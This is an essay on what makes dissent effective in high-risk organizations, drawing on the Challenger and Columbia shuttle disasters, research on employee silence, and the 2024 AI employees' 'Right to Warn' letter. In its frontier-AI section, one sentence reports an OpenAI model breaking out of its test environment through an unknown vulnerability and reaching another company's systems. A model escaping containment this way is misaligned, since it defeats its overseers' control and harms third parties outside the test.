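# What makes dissent count in high-risk organizations: channels, protection, standing and influence on decisions

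## Dissent in high-risk organizations

A high-risk organization is one whose errors can cause death or large, hard-to-reverse harm, often to people outside it. Examples include space agencies, airlines, chemical plants, hospitals and nuclear power plants, as well as the regulators that license them, since a mistaken approval can allow the same accidents. People who work in these organizations often notice a danger before anyone else does, and some object to the decision that would cause it. A manager may then stop the work, explain why the objection is mistaken, or thank the objector and continue as before. The response depends partly on the people involved and partly on what rules, if any, the organization had set beforehand.

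### Who bears the risk and who sees it

Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote about enterprises that could kill hundreds of people at once. A *Book Review* of it, prepared for a university course, quotes his list of those in danger: operators, passengers, innocent bystanders and future generations. Operators and passengers know they have entered a plant or boarded an aircraft, but bystanders and future generations have not agreed to the risk and cannot inspect anything. An objection from inside the organization may therefore be the only one anyone makes on their behalf.

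"High-risk" describes only what is at stake in an organization's work, not how well the organization is run. It is easily confused with "high-reliability", a term from the same field that describes success. In an interview with Vanderbilt University, Karlene Roberts, a pioneer of high-reliability research, gave the original definition of a highly reliable organization as one that works in technically demanding conditions and prevents errors with catastrophic consequences. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also criticize the literature for confusing reliability with safety. This difference matters for anyone who objects to a plan, because every part of a plant can meet its specification every time while the specification itself is dangerous. An engineer who raises that problem has no broken part to show as evidence.

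Insiders see hazards early because the evidence turns up in their work: an odd test reading, a drawing that does not match the part, or a repair that had to be done twice. Outsiders see the finished product and the documents the organization chooses or is required to publish. Engineers at a NASA contractor used their inside knowledge to argue against launching the space shuttle Challenger the night before it broke apart in 1986. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions*, a safety message to its staff, acknowledges mishaps and tragedies in which people had technically sound differing views that decision-makers never heard. Some of those people worked outside the agency, so "insider" has to include contractors.

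The insiders' advantage has limits. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms. They also argue that outside evaluators find what a developer's own staff overlook, because they are more numerous and more varied. This is a fair point about harms that appear once a product is in use, but it applies less to hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. Where the first failure could kill hundreds of people, a useful warning has to come before the launch or start-up, when the people with the test results mostly work for the organization.

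### What counts as dissent

Dissent is disagreement with a decision, plan or official position, stated by someone who has relevant knowledge and wants it changed. Private doubts do not qualify, because nobody else can consider them. Complaints from people who are content for the plan to go ahead do not qualify either.

NASA's *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (2020) sets a similar threshold. A team member who assesses a decision can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The handbook reserves that term for a substantive disagreement with a decision that the person judges to be against NASA's interest and important enough for higher management to review promptly. The dissenter has to request the procedure and offer a clear and sound rationale; "vague or unyielding opposition" is not enough. An older set of NASA slides, *Dissenting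 Opinion Process*, lists remarks that do not qualify, including "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) describes a dissenter in the same process as someone who holds that the decision needs to change for the good of NASA, which includes safety, the mission and the individual project.

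The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) defines a differing professional opinion as a position that departs from an established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission. Objections to documents still in draft go through a separate procedure. Dissent in general is broader than what these two procedures cover. For example, an engineer who tells a meeting that tomorrow's launch should be delayed, and explains why, is dissenting even if she doesn't fill in a form.

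Three things look similar to dissent. One is a complaint about one's own treatment. An employee whom a manager has bullied or passed over for promotion wants a remedy for herself, and organizations usually handle such complaints separately. NASA has a separate grievance system for employment-related matters, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission excludes grievances and allegations of misconduct and reprisal from its differing-opinion program. When a manager punishes someone for dissenting, there are two disputes, one about the punishment and one about the hazard. A tribunal can settle the first entirely in the employee's favour while the hazard remains.

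An incident report records that something happened, such as a leak, a false alarm or a near miss. Safety specialists value these reports because they reveal accident precursors, which *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) defines as events that must occur for an accident to happen. Filing a report doesn't require disagreeing with anyone, so a plant can collect thousands a year and still have no one who will say that a plan is wrong. A person who reports a leak begins to dissent if she adds that it is a reason to postpone a planned start-up.

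Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organization. It often overlaps with dissent. *Whistleblowing for employees*, the British government's guidance, lists reports of crimes, cover-ups and danger to someone's health and safety as legally protected, and generally excludes personal grievances. But a clerk who discovers forged inspection records and passes them to the police is blowing the whistle without contesting any technical judgment. Two honest engineers can also read the same data differently with no wrongdoing on either side, and much of the dissent in hazardous work is disagreement of this sort. A whistleblower law written to expose misconduct may do little for someone who merely thinks her colleagues have made a mistake.

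### When dissent matters

Dissent matters in an organization when a well-founded objection has a real chance of changing the decision. An objection is well-founded if the evidence and reasoning available at the time support it, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

The definition does not require dissenters to win. If a manager hears an engineer's objection, weighs it and rightly overrules it, the engineer has no grounds for saying that the organization failed her. Both American agencies expect some dissenters to be overruled. At NASA, an authority that rejects a formal dissent must explain the decision to the person who raised it and to those higher up the chain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects employees to carry out the tasks that follow from the final decision on their differing opinion, even if they still disagree. Hazardous work involves so much uncertainty that someone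 can nearly always find a reason to wait. If every objection prevailed, little work would start, and delay also harms people when a plant makes medicine or an aircraft carries it.

The definition does require that the outcome depend on the quality of the objection. If a company reverses one decision in ten, but does so as often for weak objections as for strong ones, its dissenters sometimes get the outcome they wanted, but their evidence has no effect on it. Evidence also has no effect when a company listens courteously to everyone after the date can no longer be changed.

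For these reasons, it is hard to tell from a single case whether dissent mattered. The outcome does not prove whether the manager was right to overrule the doubter given what was known at the time, since a bad decision can end in a safe start-up and a reasonable one in an accident. Two more informative questions are whether the objection arrived while the decision was still open and whether the reasons for rejecting it addressed the evidence behind it. Even then, whether dissent has a real chance of influencing decisions depends on how an organization handles many objections over time, and few organizations publish enough about this for an outsider to estimate that chance.

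In an invented example, an engineer at a chemical plant doubts, the day before a start-up, that a relief valve will open at the right pressure. The plant manager is the decision-maker, whose approval the start-up needs. There is *tolerance of criticism* if the engineer and her colleagues share the expectation that nobody around her will punish or shun her for voicing her doubt at the morning meeting. There is a *channel* if a defined route carries her concern that same day to someone with the duty and the means to act on it. There is *protection* if rules and arrangements prevent retaliation, whether dismissal or a quiet exclusion from the next project, or compensate her for it. She has *standing* if she is entitled to have her objection recorded, examined and answered with reasons, and the plant manager cannot refuse. Her objection has *decision influence* if it can alter, delay or stop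 the start-up, for instance because nobody may open the feed line until a technician has tested the valve.

### Frontier AI laboratories and the letter of 2024

In the 2020s, the question of what makes dissent count arose in the AI industry, which had little tradition of safety engineering. Bommasani and colleagues describe foundation models as general-purpose AI models that take very large amounts of data and computing power to produce and serve as the base for many different applications. The most capable of these are called frontier models, and the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier AI laboratories. The hazardous steps in their work are decisions to train a model, to give it access to tools and networks, or to release it.

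In 2024, the case for grouping AI companies with nuclear plants rested largely on forecasts. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, and that experts disagreed about how likely this was. The case has since become less hypothetical. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, through a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody died, but an error inside one organization had affected another that had no part in the test.

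Two features of the industry gave its employees' objections unusual weight. First, outsiders could see little. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Bommasani and colleagues, scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average was 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for information about the measures against them. Second, whistleblower law has a gap. Many statutes protect people who report violations of law, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, as the same report points out.

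In the spring of 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people, left the company. Their departures deepened existing concerns about its safety practices, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* recounts, and OpenAI responded by forming a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had also left. Quartz quoted him as saying he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. He had turned down an exit agreement that would have limited what he could say.

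On 4 June 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the committee, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Ramana Kumar and ten others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while employed at a frontier laboratory. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

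The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the various risks are. They said the companies have only weak obligations to share any of this with governments, and strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. The signatories reasoned that until governments supervise the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements stopped those employees from speaking to anyone except the companies, and ordinary whistleblower protection did not help with risks that no law yet covered.

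The signatories made four requests of the companies:

1. To make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism by interfering with money that an employee has already earned.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
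3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request came with a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, the signatories accepted that employees should try it before going public.

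The letter thus made separate requests for a culture of open criticism, a reporting process and protection. People who had worked inside these companies did not assume that any one of these would bring about the others, and they considered the existing arrangements insufficient. The request for open criticism, the third in the letter, goes further than tolerance among colleagues because it includes permission to address the public. OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline, The Decoder reported at the time, and the new committee, whose members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. The reporting process in the second request would have bypassed management and gone to the company's board and outside bodies.

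The signatories' four requests were mainly for the freedom to warn. A company could have granted all of them without having to give a reasoned answer to a concern or delay a model's release while someone investigated.

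## Why tolerance of criticism is necessary but not enough

The letter's signatories wanted to be free to give warnings, and that freedom depends first on how colleagues and managers react. Tolerance of criticism is a shared expectation that people won't be punished for disagreeing openly, and that expectation can be wrong. An engineer may keep her doubts from a manager who would have welcomed them, or share them with one who has praised candour for years but then leaves her off the next project.

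### Two beliefs that keep people quiet

Researchers usually study tolerance as part of *psychological safety*, a concept that Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School developed in 1999 while studying how teams learn. People who lack psychological safety believe that acting may have harmful interpersonal consequences, according to a Research Square summary of later research. The concept is broader than tolerance of criticism because it also covers asking for help and admitting mistakes, neither of which requires disagreeing with anyone.

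The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) summarizes a workshop at which Edmondson listed barriers to raising safety concerns: oppressive hierarchies, fear of seeming incompetent and fear of seeming negative. None of these involves a formal penalty. A hospital could ban reprisals and still have nurses who say nothing because they don't want to look foolish in front of a surgeon.

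Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken of New York University introduced the term *organizational silence* for the widespread withholding of concerns from superiors. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they link it to employees' tendency to believe that speaking up will have negative repercussions and that it will make no difference. They also cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors believed that their employer encouraged staff to speak their minds.

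*Fear* is the belief that "they will punish me for this", and *futility* is the belief that "nothing will change". Managers can reduce fear by reacting well to bad news. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, a review from the professional society for workplace psychology, explains that trust and psychological safety make people more comfortable speaking because they lower the perceived risk. It is harder to talk people out of futility. Employees are right to believe that nothing will change if they have watched a friendly manager thank every objector for years and never change a plan.

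### The argument in steps

The claim that tolerance is necessary but not enough rests on four premises:

1. Hazards first become known to scattered individuals, such as the technician who ran a test or the engineer who compared two drawings.
2. These individuals will usually speak only if speaking seems safe.
3. What they say changes a decision only if it reaches the decision-maker, someone examines it, and it can still alter the outcome.
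4. Tolerance makes people more willing to speak. It does not carry the message upward, oblige anyone to examine it or give it any power over the decision.

If all four hold, an organization that doesn't tolerate criticism will miss most of the warnings its own people could give. Tolerance alone lets people give those warnings, but the organization will often carry on as before.

People sometimes speak up even when it seems unsafe. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) mentions Sherron Watkins, a vice-president of the energy company Enron, who took her concerns to her bosses despite what she called "a culture of intimidation". The paper also suggests routes outside the hierarchy, such as an ombudsman who keeps names confidential. Such a route can get a warning out of an intolerant department, so not every warning depends on tolerance. But an organization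 without tolerance has to rely on unusually brave people and on confidential sources, who are harder to question about technical details.

Managers may also believe that they tolerate criticism when they don't. Cambridge Judge Business School (2016) describes a study of 138 pairs of employees and co-workers in Belgium. The more "constructive resistance" to a supervisor a co-worker saw in an employee, the more abusive behaviour the employee reported from that supervisor, such as ridicule, rudeness or the silent treatment. The study doesn't establish which came first, since a bullying supervisor may provoke resistance as well as punish it. Still, employees who see a colleague get the silent treatment after an argument are likely to conclude that disagreeing is risky, whatever the company's policy on open debate.

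### What surveys find about fear and futility

In one of several studies of why people keep quiet, Milliken and her co-authors interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, recruited from part-time management classes. Of the 40, 34 had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Asked why, 30 percent of the sample mentioned fear of a negative label such as "troublemaker", 27.5 percent fear of damaging a relationship, 25 percent a belief that speaking up would be futile, and 22.5 percent fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. People could give several reasons. Some form of fear was therefore a more common reason than futility, but fear of retaliation was slightly less common.

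In larger surveys, people cite futility more often than fear as a reason for staying silent. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26 percent of respondents said they withheld information about problems or possible improvements because speaking up felt futile, and 20 percent because they feared personal consequences. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes these figures from the researchers, who also found that in a large multinational corporation, futility was 1.8 times as common a reason as fear for withholding ideas from direct supervisors. An article by Detert, Burris and Harrison on myths about employee silence gives almost the same shares, more than 25 percent and about 20 percent, but it probably draws on the same survey and so is not independent confirmation.

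The findings differ partly because the interviewers asked about concerns that had troubled people and counted several kinds of fear separately, while the survey included routine problems and small improvements. An employee who doesn't bother to complain about a slow purchasing form might respond differently to a cracked pipe. Both methods also rely on people's accounts of their own motives, and "it would have been a waste of time" is easier to admit than "I was afraid". Kish-Gephart and Detert, who study fear as an emotion, consider its role in organizations powerful and pervasive. The figures show that futility is common and distinct from fear, but not which is more common in hazardous work.

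Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, asked whether speaking up and keeping quiet are opposites. In this research, *voice* is how often employees volunteer constructive ideas or issues, and *silence* is how far they intentionally withhold them. Someone can do a lot of both, for instance by suggesting improvements every week but never mentioning her main worry. They pooled 162 papers and then repeated the test in a six-month panel study, according to Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*. The average correlation between voice and silence was only −0.15, where −1 would make them exact opposites. Psychological safety had the stronger relationship with silence, while voice depended more on *perceived impact*, the sense that one's opinion matters and can change something.

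Tolerating criticism is not enough to make people fully willing to speak. It mainly stops them from holding things back. Whether they volunteer objections seems to depend more on whether they think objecting can have an effect, and that belief depends on what happened to earlier objections.

### The Challenger teleconference

The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, the engineers who saw the danger warned of it openly for hours. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from testimony.

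Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the solid rocket motors for the shuttle's boosters. Pairs of O-rings, a primary seal and a backup, kept hot gas from escaping through the motors' joints. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the booster project, but authority over the launch belonged to more senior officials, Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, and Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight.

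On the afternoon of 27 January, Robert Ebeling of Thiokol learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. He called a meeting of engineers, who insisted that this was far below any temperature they had data for. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's liaison at the launch site, asked for a teleconference with Marshall and told Ebeling that this should be an engineering decision, not one for program managers.

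In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol said it thought NASA should delay the launch. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, then advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz later confirmed to the Commission that he himself had decided not to alert Aldrich.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a member of Thiokol's task force on the seals, explained that the O-rings would harden in the cold and might seal too slowly. He compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary seal was late, the backup might not hold either. On the coldest flight so far, a year earlier, hot gas had got past the primary seal and left the grease behind it jet black. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much more had got past on the cold flight, but when others asked him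 to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any previous flight.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not go against it. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data. He also complained that the company was creating a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty.

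During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson put a pad in front of the managers and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he realized he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease and then gave up as well. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

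When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Joe Kilminster of Thiokol read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. After the call, McDonald, who was in Florida with the NASA managers, argued again for a delay. They told him it was not his concern and they would pass his points on as advice. Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich by phone about ice on the launch pad and rough seas in the booster recovery area. Neither mentioned the O-rings. Mulloy thought that issue belonged to his own level of management and had been resolved there. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

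By the usual standards, people on the call were free to speak. Hardy testified that nobody who wanted to make a point was restrained, and Boisjoly told the Commission, "I had my say." Boisjoly did feel pressure in NASA's comments, and Mason thought they had affected the engineers more than the managers. Even so, futility explains the silence at the end of the call better than fear does. Boisjoly stopped arguing when he saw that he couldn't get anyone to listen, and he later said there had been no point in doing more.

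NASA's officials had reasons to be sceptical. They said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", as the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported, and the leak on the warm flight was a fair challenge. The problem was how the managers examined the objection. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. The managers' final rationale also relied on the backup seal holding if the primary one failed, although Boisjoly had questioned whether it would.

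The objection also did not reach the people with authority over the launch. The Commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked Moore, Aldrich and two other senior officials whether they had known of Thiokol's objections beforehand, and all four said no. One of them, launch director Gene Thomas, testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if it had known of them. Such statements are easy to make after a disaster, so they are weaker evidence than Hardy's assurance, which he gave during the call, before the accident. A refusal from Thiokol would very probably have stopped the launch, but only the company's managers could issue one.

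Challenger is therefore strong evidence that tolerance is not enough. It can't show whether tolerance is necessary, because these engineers did speak. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives organizational causes as much weight as the physical one.

### Multiplying the chances

An invented example makes the argument more exact. Suppose a chemical plant has a dangerous fault. There is a 0.8 chance that an employee notices it. If she notices, there is a 0.9 chance that she speaks, and if she speaks, a 0.5 chance that her objection reaches the decision-maker. Once there, it has a 0.4 chance that someone examines it, and an objection that someone has examined has a 0.3 chance of altering the outcome. Each chance assumes that the previous step has happened, so they multiply:

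0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0432, or about 4.3 percent.

| Situation (invented figures) | Notices × speaks × reaches × examined × alters | Chance of changing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 4.3% |
| Everyone who notices speaks | 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 4.8% |
| Examined objections alter the outcome twice as often | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 8.6% |
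| Few who notice speak | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.5% |
| Every step after speaking works well | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 52% |
| Every step after speaking works well, but few speak | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 5.8% |

Perfect willingness to speak adds only half a percentage point to the result because 90 percent of those who notice a problem already speak. The result would double if any one of three chances doubled: that an objection reaches the decision-maker, that someone examines it, or that an examined objection changes the outcome. But if fear cuts the chance of speaking to 10 percent, the result falls to 0.5 percent, and even excellent arrangements for handling objections raise it to only 5.8 percent. In that sense tolerance is necessary, but raising the result from 4.8 to 52 percent also requires those arrangements.

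In many workplaces, 0.9 would be a high figure for speaking up. The Batten School's *Quiet Quitting and Great Resignation Have Common Cause* describes a simulation in which James Detert had students between about 25 and 50 years old hear offensive remarks. More than three times as many noticed the first remark as spoke up. Offensive remarks differ from technical hazards, but if fewer than a third of those who noticed a hazard spoke up, an organization could triple its result through tolerance alone, so the gain depends on how many people already speak up.

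The calculation also covers only one employee. If ten people each had an independent 4.3 percent chance of changing the decision, at least one would succeed about 36 percent of the time. In practice, their chances are rarely independent, because their objections tend to go to the same decision-maker. Thiokol's engineers first recommended against the launch unanimously, as far as Boisjoly knew, and the same few managers overruled them all.

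Treating the chances as fixed is a bigger simplification, because people watch what happens to objections and adjust. Of the 34 people in the interviews who had felt unable to raise an issue, 26 said that colleagues knew about it and were uncomfortable raising it too. Several had learned to keep quiet from what happened to others. One woman knew that a colleague had already taken the matter to the boss and got nowhere, so she expected that raising it again would only make a bad impression. Morrison and Milliken suggest that silence and futility can reinforce each other until employees reach *learned helplessness*, in which they stop trying because they have learned that nothing they do has any effect.

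Suppose employees at the invented plant notice how seldom objections change anything, and their chance of speaking halves to 0.45. The overall chance then drops to 2.2 percent, even though no manager has become less tolerant. If objections instead start to alter decisions more often, more people may decide that speaking is worth the trouble, which would make the true gain larger than the one in the table. Openness may also have a drawback, because a manager who receives many more objections, including weak ones, has less time to examine each.

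### Empty rules and scarce experts

If tolerating criticism isn't enough, the obvious remedy is to add rules about who must hear an objection and what they must do about it. Sceptics would say these rules won't work without the right culture, because managers who don't want bad news will fill in the forms and carry on as before.

Much in the Challenger record supports the sceptic. NASA had a readiness review with several levels, and the Commission accepted that people had followed the procedure. The review produced several inches of paper, with no mention of the O-ring problems in the booster joints. In 1985, after an inspection found damage to a backup seal, NASA placed a launch constraint, a formal bar to launching, on later flights. Mulloy waived it six times in a row, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew that it existed. Rules can also give people an excuse for silence. William Lucas, the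 director of Marshall, heard about Thiokol's concerns before the launch and told the Commission that the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass them on.

However, the launch constraint was badly designed as well as badly observed. The manager of the booster project could lift it himself, without telling the people responsible for the launch. The Commission criticized the lack of any system that forced all levels of management to consider constraints and waivers. The constraint would have been harder to waive if someone outside the project had to consent, as under the separate technical authority that NASA later created. Determined managers might still have found a way round it. The sceptic is right that rules are not sufficient either, but that follows from the multiplication and is no reason to do without them. Good rules may even improve the culture, because an employee who has seen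 a colleague's objection get a serious answer has less reason to think her own would be futile.

Another objection is that scarce experts get their way without rules. A frontier AI laboratory may have only a handful of people who understand a particular system, and managers who would struggle to replace them have strong reason to listen. On this view, tolerance and a strong job market are enough to make dissent count.

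Expertise does earn people a hearing, but it didn't get Boisjoly and Thompson the decision they wanted, even though they had worked directly on the seal problem and Boisjoly had inspected the flown hardware himself. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others on their team and had to compromise on analytical practices they found important. Her example is brief and involves no physical hazard, but these data scientists are the kind of technical specialists the objection is about.

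A scarce expert has leverage mostly because she might leave. She can't threaten to leave every month, and if she does go, the organization loses someone who understood the hazard. Employees have more bargaining power when they act together, but Thiokol's engineers had only an afternoon and an evening before the launch. An individual's leverage also depends on how hard she is to replace, which has little to do with whether she is right, so a star researcher can hold up a release on a weak hunch when a junior tester with good evidence may have no leverage. In Milliken's interviews, 32.5 percent of the sample explained their silence partly by personal characteristics such as a lack of experience, tenure or rank.

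## How a concern reaches someone who can act

A junior tester with good evidence but no bargaining power depends on other people to pass her concern upward. She needs a channel, meaning a route to someone with the duty and the means to act. An organization can have several hotlines and inboxes, none of which reaches such a person.

### Four tests of a channel

A route counts as a channel if it passes four tests:

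1. The sender knows it exists and how to use it.
2. It avoids the person she is complaining about.
3. It ends with someone who must act.
4. She learns the result.

Someone who "must act" on a concern has to look into it and decide what to do, and may conclude that the plan is sound. That person also needs the means to change the plan, which depends on when the concern arrives. A safety director who reads about a faulty valve a week after the start-up can order a repair but can't prevent the start-up.

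The sender needs to learn the result. Otherwise she can't tell whether the recipient rejected her concern, misunderstood it or never read it, and she may assume that someone is dealing with it. If she learns that technicians tested the wrong valve, for example, she can correct them. A short message about the outcome is enough for this purpose. A right to a reasoned answer is a stronger entitlement and a matter of standing.

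### Six common routes

Most concerns go to the line manager, and usually they should. The manager knows the work, can ask questions and may be able to fix the problem quickly. This route fails when the manager made the decision being questioned or has a deadline to meet. It also becomes less reliable with each additional manager the concern must pass through. If there are four managers and each has an 80 percent chance of passing the concern on, it reaches the top only 41 percent of the time.

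A senior manager with an *open door* invites anyone to come and talk. This bypasses the levels in between, but people must be brave enough to go, and often there is no record of what they said. The senior manager has promised only to listen, and may well ask the person's line manager for his view, which reveals who complained.

A *hotline* takes calls at any hour, often anonymously, and keeps them from the caller's own managers. Companies set up hotlines mainly to receive reports of theft, harassment and fraud. The person who answers may work for an outside contractor and forward everything to the legal or personnel department, where nobody can judge a technical question such as whether a seal will hold in the cold.

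An *organizational ombudsman* is a neutral official who hears concerns in confidence and helps people decide what to do with them. This suits someone who isn't sure how serious a concern is or whom to tell. But the ombudsman usually can't order anyone to act, and telling one often doesn't count as formally notifying the organization.

A *direct route to the board* bypasses management and reaches people who can overrule the chief executive. But directors may meet only a few times a year and may get most of their technical information from the managers whose decision is in dispute, so the route works better if the board has its own experts. Among AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have internal channels for raising concerns, and California requires large developers to offer an anonymous process for doing so.

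A *shared industry reporting system* collects reports from many companies and passes the lessons on to all of them. It can reveal a pattern that no single company would notice, but the people who run it have no authority over any company's decisions.

### The requests for pictures of Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reconstructed the following two weeks from emails, logs and interviews. Engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike the morning after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Specialists from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. They wanted the US military, which could photograph spacecraft in orbit, to take pictures of the wing.

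NASA's managers received three separate requests:

| Date | Who asked | Who received the request | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, chair of the group that reviewed the launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Agreed to explore it, and phoned a military representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, for employees on the team | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Phoned the military, but only to ask what getting pictures would involve |
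| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, for the whole team | Paul Shack, manager of the shuttle engineering office at Johnson Space Center | Told Rocha the next day that the program was not asking for pictures |

All three requests for pictures failed on the morning of 22 January. Hale had asked the military to start planning and had asked Phil Engelauf, of the directorate that ran Mission Control, to make the request official. Austin then told Linda Ham about the calls. Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which made the main decisions during the flight. She asked Engelauf and three other managers whether there was a "requirement" for pictures. They all said they hadn't requested any and knew of no official request. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

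Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, although its members were analysing the strike. She later said she hadn't known they wanted pictures. She did ask several managers, including Ralph Roe, who ran the shuttle's vehicle engineering office. Shack's reply to Rocha passed on Roe's position that his office wasn't requesting outside help. The team took this as a refusal of its own request, but it was partly a response to Hale's.

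The team had also heard that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board's investigators asked what this meant, most team members shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was bad before it could get the pictures it needed to assess that damage. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", then showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He later explained that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

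Several people could still have reopened the matter. Barbara Conte, who worked in Engelauf's directorate, offered to pursue the request, but Rocha declined because he thought the program's managers would have to support it. She raised his concern anyway with Leroy Cain, a flight director, who checked with Engelauf and called it "a dead issue". Mike Card, a safety manager at NASA headquarters, spoke to Bryan O'Connor, the agency's top safety official, who deferred to the shuttle managers. On 29 January, Card discussed an offer of military pictures with William Readdy, the head of space flight. Readdy accepted the offer as long as taking the pictures didn't interfere with the mission, but the military never took any. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

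Each of these people could pass the request on or let it drop, and none had a duty to answer the engineers. The official route ran from the engineers supporting Mission Control to Ham's team and then to a flight dynamics officer, who could make a request to the military. But NASA hadn't designated the Debris Assessment Team as a "Tiger Team", a status that would have given it set procedures and placed it under the program's managers. Without direction, the team sent its request through Rocha's engineering department, and the managers regarded it as an engineer's wish rather than an operational need. The route through the safety staff led back to the same managers. The engineers heard a result, but it was misleading.

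Rocha's own account, *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011), lists emails that managers never answered and confusion about who owned the problem. Rocha asked whether the team should have submitted a "chit", a formal request that would have forced an official response. Ham might have refused a chit too, but she would have known who was asking, and the team would have known that she had refused. Rocha also listed the routes open to NASA's engineers by 2011, including an ombudsman's office and anonymous forms at Mission Management Team meetings. He thought managers by then invited dissent less actively than they had just after the accident.

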